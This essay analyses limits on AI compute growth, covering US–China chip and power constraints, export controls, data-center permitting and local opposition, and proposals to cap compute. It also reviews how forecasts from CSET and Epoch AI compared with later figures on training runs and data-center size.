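Chinese factories can't easily make up the difference. Shilov reported in September 2026 that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. By then Nvidia will also get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

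### What scarcity has cost Chinese developers

By late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or over $100,000 per chip, according to AsiaOne. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Memory prices and H200 rents rose outside China too, so government restrictions don't account for all of the increase. Servers with smuggled Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

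Chinese chips also cost more for the same computing power. On Epoch AI's figures, Horinger cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. A one-gigawatt American site with 480,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, at the $48 billion assumed earlier, would cost about $40,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so engineers also have to spend time on problems that Nvidia's customers mostly avoid.

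Companies have also bought less powerful substitutes that the export rules allow. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of one such Nvidia graphics card, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

Chinese labs seem to lag by less time than the difference in compute would suggest. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and American compute at roughly seven times China's. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, China's would take about 2.1 years to grow sevenfold. Chinese labs may be keeping up by copying methods American labs have already tested and by learning from American models. America's compute is also divided among many companies and uses, so a Chinese lab doesn't compete with all of it. We can't tell how much of the estimated six-to-nine-month lag the controls caused.

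### Do chips matter more than power?

The comparison suggests that chips have mattered more than electricity so far. China could add far more electricity than its AI companies needed, but it still has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and its companies paid triple the previous price for an old chip. The United States took 78% of new compute despite long waits for grid connections. Extra power let Huawei use less efficient chips but couldn't make up for having too few of them.

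The comparison between the United States and China is evidence about the shortages they actually faced. A country with more chips than it can run needs more power, which wouldn't help a country that is short of chips. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if the United States kept adding chips at the recent rate for another five years. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China could overtake the United States in compute after 2030, once it masters EUV lithography and American power shortages get worse.

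The two countries also differ in too many other ways for this to be a clean test. American companies have more revenue and invest several times as much in AI, so they would probably have more compute even without export controls. They attract researchers from around the world, including many from China. Beijing's import limits make the chip shortage worse, so American rules are only part of its cause. Chinese companies that rent compute abroad use foreign electricity, so China's own grid matters less to them.

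The data are also better for the United States than for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Missing data could make the gap between the two countries look larger than it is, but the gap would disappear only if the data omitted most of China's AI chips.

CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028. Critics of the export controls, including Nvidia, have argued that a ban guarantees Huawei customers, whose purchases would fund its next generation of chips. Both effects are real, but a restriction removes compute immediately, while Huawei needs years to build up memory production. And since Beijing has kept H200s out even when Washington would allow them, loosening the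 controls might hold Huawei back less than Nvidia hopes.

### Federal help and local opposition

American electricity policy mostly aims to increase supply. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand, along with their power plants and transmission lines, and to offer federal land for these projects. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites to start with: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

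Building data centers on federal land helps because the government both owns the site and reviews the project, and former nuclear sites often have strong grid connections nearby. But most data centers are on private land and never need a full federal environmental review. Their developers wait for local zoning, state air permits and transformers. Faster federal permits should therefore help long power lines and gas pipelines more than data centers, but the lines and pipelines take years to build even with a permit.

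Federal rules on connecting large users could matter more. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider taking charge of connections to the transmission grid for users above 20 MW. Under the proposal, these users would pay for the grid upgrades they need, and those that agreed to cut their demand when power was short would have their connection requests studied faster. Two months later, FERC ordered PJM to write clearer rules for data centers built beside power plants. But states have traditionally regulated how customers connect, and federal regulators may have little room to act, since FERC rejected most of PJM's large-user plan in October 2026 partly on those grounds.

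Local governments have more power to block projects. The research service Heatmap Pro counted at least 25 American data center projects that developers cancelled after local opposition in 2025, four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have used about 4.7 GW, more than a fifth of the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expected American builders to add in 2026. The actual loss is smaller, because some of those projects would have failed anyway and others will move elsewhere.

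Residents object to data centers because of noise, water use, lost farmland and higher electricity bills, and some oppose AI itself. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause new data centers above 20 MW until November 2027. It would have been the first statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it. Maine has few data centers, so the pause would have had little effect on national supply, while a similar law in Virginia or Texas would have a much larger effect.

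A local ban often moves a project a short distance rather than stopping it. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data center called Project Blue. The developer continued on the same land, outside the city limits, but responded to the opposition by switching to a cooling system that uses much less water.

### Should governments limit compute on purpose?

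For people who think AI is advancing too fast, a shortage of compute is useful because it gives researchers time to make AI systems safer and governments time to write laws. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national pause on new data centers, partly for this reason. Compute is also easier to limit than algorithms or data because large clusters are hard to hide and only a few companies make the chips and the machines used to manufacture them.

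Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, proposed a much stricter limit in November 2025. Under their draft international agreement, countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would reach the training limit in 29 days. Leading labs passed that level years ago, so the ban would reverse the growth in training compute.

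Opponents of limits fear that they would let China take the lead. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have little time to pull ahead. Parrack (2026) counters in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can slow down without losing its main advantage over China, which is about nine times as much compute rather than a research lead of a few months. Parrack argues that as AI does more of the research, the United States can use that compute to run more AI researchers and make faster progress.

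Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when American companies can't. This is a serious concern because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each used an average of 7 to 10% of the world's AI compute in 2025. China's share is about 10%, so a single national project could have as much compute as a leading American lab. In practice, China would struggle to combine chips of different makes at scattered sites, and it would have to take those chips away from companies already using them.

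Parrack's argument also supports delaying new models better than it supports capping data centers. If American labs delay a new model but keep buying chips, the country keeps its advantage in compute and can speed up again later. Under a cap on American data centers, it would gradually lose that advantage.

An American cap on new data centers might not reduce the world's total compute much. When Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, before cautiously resuming in 2022, developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk thinks Johor has the largest of the foreign clusters that Chinese companies use. As long as chips are scarcer than sites, other buyers would take the chips that an American cap kept out of the country. Many would go to countries with spare power, such as the Gulf states, and strong export controls would be needed to keep the rest from reaching China.

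However, a company that moves abroad has to find power, builders and a government it trusts, which may delay the new site by a year or two. China's experience also shows that customers replace only part of the supply that a restriction removes. Chinese companies found ways to rent, smuggle and build chips, yet they still have far less compute than their American rivals.

A limit on chip production would be much harder to escape than a limit on data centers, because nobody could install chips that TSMC hadn't made. It would need the agreement of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and probably China. Even then the effect would be gradual, because the chips already installed would keep running and researchers would keep finding ways to do more with them. On the earlier assumptions, halving the world's chip sales for a year would slow growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale,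 by about a third.

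## How have forecasts of these limits fared?

Since at least 2022, researchers have predicted that cost, chips or electricity would soon slow the growth of AI compute. Growth did slow early in the decade, but since then it has mostly been faster than they expected. Their forecasts for 2030 can't be checked yet. Epoch AI made most of the best-known forecasts and also supplies much of the data for checking them, so the checks are less independent than they should be.

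### The 2022 forecast of a slowdown

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave one of the most detailed early forecasts. It started from an OpenAI finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an 11.5-fold increase each year. It then calculated what this trend would cost at the rates Google charged for its TPUs.

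At those prices, the largest training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023. In October 2024, it would pass $450 billion, the same share of American GDP that the Apollo program took each year. By June 2026, it would cost more than the entire American GDP. Even if the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, that last date would slip only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

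They were right about that. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used less than a fifth of the training compute that the trend implied for its release date. By July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, the trend implied a training run of about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. *Power & grid demand*, an undated page that reproduces Epoch AI's data, puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 900 times less.

But compute still grew 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, or about 4.2-fold a year. Lohn and Musser had expected progress to depend much more on better algorithms and specialized models, and advised governments to invest in talent rather than simply outspend rivals on compute. They correctly predicted that compute growth would slow, but it remained fast enough for developers to keep relying on scale.

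They expected a slowdown because of cost, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating many processors. The coordination argument turned out to be the weakest. Their largest example used 4,480 GPUs, and they reported that some experts doubted developers could split such models across many more. About three years later, xAI trained Grok 3 after building a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs.

They also made a large error on chip supply, in the other direction. They estimated that 28 million Nvidia GPUs reached data centers each year, while Epoch AI later cited 2.64 million for 2022. They suspected that their number was too high but pointed out that it hardly mattered. Demand on that trend grows tenfold in 11 months, so even a tenfold error in supply moves the date by less than a year.

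The forecast about cost is harder to judge. Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on a single model as the search for the Higgs boson cost, and OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost only about $0.5 billion in total. But companies also buy chips to run experiments and serve customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated in June that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on compute clusters that year, or about 2% of GDP, compared with 2.2% for the Apollo program.

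The price of compute matters more on the slower trend. Lohn and Musser put the cost of training GPT-3 at $1.65 million. If training compute grew 4.2-fold a year from there and prices never fell, a run would cost $450 billion in about 2029. If a dollar bought 49% more compute each year, as Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, a run would reach that cost in about 2032.

### How Epoch AI estimated the largest run for 2030

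In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that power, chips, data and communication delays would each allow. The estimates did not account for whether companies would want to pay for a run that large.

For power, the study began with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, or 5,000 times as much. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

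27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

To see whether a developer could get 6 GW, Epoch AI used growth forecasts from utilities and independent analysts. These implied that American data centers of all kinds could expand from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the most power might have a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run:

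30 GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW

Allowing for uncertainty at each step widened the estimate to between 2 and 45 GW of power across many sites. A single campus could probably supply 1 to 5 GW.

The study projected that chip production would grow 30 to 100% a year, in line with planned growth in packaging and high-bandwidth memory. It then subtracted the chips that rival labs would own and those that would be serving users. Its median estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for one training run.

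Data limits the size of a training run because developers usually increase a model's size and its training data together. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 30 times as much text as the largest known training set. A model 30 times as large, trained on 30 times as much text, needs 900 times as much compute, so Epoch AI put the limit for text alone at 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Including images and video raised the limit. The study left out AI-generated data.

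The last limit is latency. Developers train a model on one batch of data per step, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order. More chips can share the work in each layer, but they then have to exchange results, which takes a minimum amount of time. Larger batches reduce the number of steps needed, but beyond a certain size, enlarging them adds little to what the model learns per step. The number of steps that fit in a run of fixed length is therefore limited, however many chips the developer owns.

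| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Power, many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2 × 10³¹ |

The middle estimate for chips is Epoch AI's median, and the others are the midpoints of its ranges on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's overall estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and just enough for the fourfold trend to continue.

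Power had the lowest limit partly because Epoch AI cautiously assumed that supply would not grow faster than utilities and analysts forecast. But it also calculated that developers could afford to build their own power plants, which would add about 20% to the cost of their chips in 2024 and 40% by 2030. Epoch AI suggested that power might be easier to expand than chips, because many more companies can build power plants than chip factories.

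### How the 2024 study looks now

The power forecast was too low. The study's central estimate was 30 GW for American AI data centers in 2030, but the world total had already reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025. If the United States had half to three quarters of that, and builders complete most of the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expected for 2026, the country will pass the 2030 estimate about four years early. One reason is that developers ordered their own generators, which the study had left out. However, Epoch AI calculated the world total from chip sales, so it may include some chips that are not yet installed in a data center.

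The chip forecast did better. It projected that production would grow 30 to 100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, so total computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Packaging capacity grew faster than planned. TSMC's announced growth of 60% a year would have brought it to about 87,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but TSMC now expects 130,000. The study did not forecast a shortage of processor wafers, but by autumn 2026 they were scarce too.

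So the study may have put the first two limits in the wrong order, at least for 2026, when chips were probably harder to get than power. Power could become the scarcer of the two before 2030, since annual chip sales are growing faster than the American grid.

The main prediction is still plausible. To get from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, the largest training run would have to grow about threefold a year, which is slower than the historical trend. But *Power & grid demand* lists no run larger than Grok 4, and it puts GPT-5 at only about a sixth of the compute of OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5. Labs may be disclosing too little for anyone to estimate their biggest runs, or they may have moved compute to experiments and inference.

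### The 2025 extrapolations

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, April 2025) took a simpler approach and extended past trends. In its data on 500 AI supercomputers, the leading systems' computing performance had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, while their power draw had doubled each year and their hardware cost had grown 1.9-fold. The largest system at the time, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, drew 300 MW and cost about $7 billion. If these trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, draw 9 GW and cost $200 billion.

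Their paper gives a figure for each year, so we can already check the early part of the forecast. The actual and planned dates come from two Epoch AI trackers, one for computing capacity and one for power, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Milestone for the largest site | Forecast date | Actual or planned date |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100-equivalents | June 2026 | March 2026 |
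| 1 million H100-equivalents | June 2027 | By autumn 2026 |
| 1 GW | June 2027 | By November 2026 |
| 3 million H100-equivalents | June 2028 | November 2027 (planned) |
| 2 GW | June 2028 | Spring 2028 (planned) |
| 9 GW | June 2030 | None in Epoch AI's data |

The largest sites are ahead of the forecast so far. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, rather than every nine as Pilz and colleagues found. Amazon's New Carlisle data center in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, was the first site to pass 1 GW. The exact month it did so is uncertain, because Epoch AI's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

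The largest site in Epoch AI's data, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028. A 9 GW site in 2030 would be four times as large, which matches the historical doubling each year. The lack of such a site today is weak evidence about 2030, because Epoch AI includes a planned data center only after construction starts. Pilz and colleagues themselves expected power to become the main constraint and thought companies would spread their largest runs over several sites.

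In 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest training run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. Epoch AI gave a 10% chance that the figure would fall below that range and a 10% chance that it would fall above it. At the growth rates behind the forecast, the largest run in late 2026 should draw roughly 0.3 to 0.5 GW. Several sites could supply that much, but labs don't publish how much of a site each run uses, so this forecast is harder to check than forecasts about sites.

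The same forecast called more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide "plausible" by 2030, which now looks cautious. It assumed that American AI data centers had about 5 GW, half the world's capacity, which implies about 10 GW worldwide. Epoch AI later estimated that the world had about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Growing from there to 100 GW in five years would take only 27% a year. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028, which also looks within reach.

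*AI in 2030*, a broader forecast by Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.3-fold a year and the leading labs' revenue about threefold. Computing power has since grown about 2.6-fold a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026.

*AI in 2030* may have been too optimistic in forecasting that the largest training runs would grow 4- to 5-fold a year and reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. It noted that these runs could grow faster than the world's total compute because each used only about 2.5% of it. But if the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year and total compute grows 2.6-fold, that share will reach 26% in late 2029, about the most that the 2024 study thought one company could devote to a run. After that, the largest runs would have to grow more slowly or last longer, and *AI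 in 2030* doubted that they would get much longer.

### Would longer lead times slow scaling?

Another 2025 essay by Epoch AI predicted a slowdown. It argued that investors don't know how much a far larger AI system will earn, so they will expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and wait for results before paying for the next step. Each step also takes longer, because a larger purchase requires new kinds of construction.

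| What a lab needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| GPUs of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | One to two years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | Two to three years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About two years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | Four to five years |

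Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase would add about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

The predicted slowdown did not appear in the first year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Growth of 2.2-fold would have meant about $37 billion. However, OpenAI's plans for 2027 suggest a mild slowdown. If it has 12 GW by the end of that year, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with threefold a year in the two years before.

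Construction has also been faster than the essay's longest example suggested. That example was Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, with completion forecast for late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. The November 2026 tracker's estimate is 2028. Epoch AI (2025) found that builders can complete gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less.

Investors didn't wait for results, as Anthropic's early loans showed. When companies start the next step before seeing the results of the last one, a longer lead time delays the first delivery but doesn't have to slow growth after that.

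The essay may be right about chip factories. Memory makers can't end the current shortage quickly, for the reason the essay gave, and no lab has yet reached the $300 billion level at which the essay predicted the longest delays. The essay also allowed that the effect could be half as large as its estimate.

### Why most forecasts were too low

The forecasts that came out too low mostly assumed that supply wouldn't respond to price. Utilities' 2024 plans covered what utilities expected to build but left out what AI companies would pay for power from other sources if utilities couldn't deliver it. Chip forecasts did better, probably because TSMC's factories have few substitutes and its expansion plans limit output for several years.

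Forecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend. In 2024, Epoch AI suggested that investors might be convinced to spend more if models like GPT-5 earned over $20 billion within a year of release. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at five times that rate. Trends in the 2024 data would not have shown this, so some of the error was bad luck. Forecasts based on 2026 revenue could be too high for the same reason.

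Forecasts that count announced projects, by contrast, tend to be too high. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) identified more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW announced since early 2021. Many of the largest would need several gigawatts from power plants that haven't been built. OpenAI's Stargate program is supposed to exceed 9 GW by 2029, but in April 2026 only the 0.3 GW at Abilene was running, according to Epoch AI.

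Even projects well under way can fall behind. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, but by June it had lowered its projection for July to 1.1 million. The 2024 study treated reports of a possible 5 GW Microsoft and OpenAI campus by 2030 as credible. That is more than twice the size of any site Epoch AI now tracks. Such a campus could still open by 2030, but only if construction starts by about 2028.
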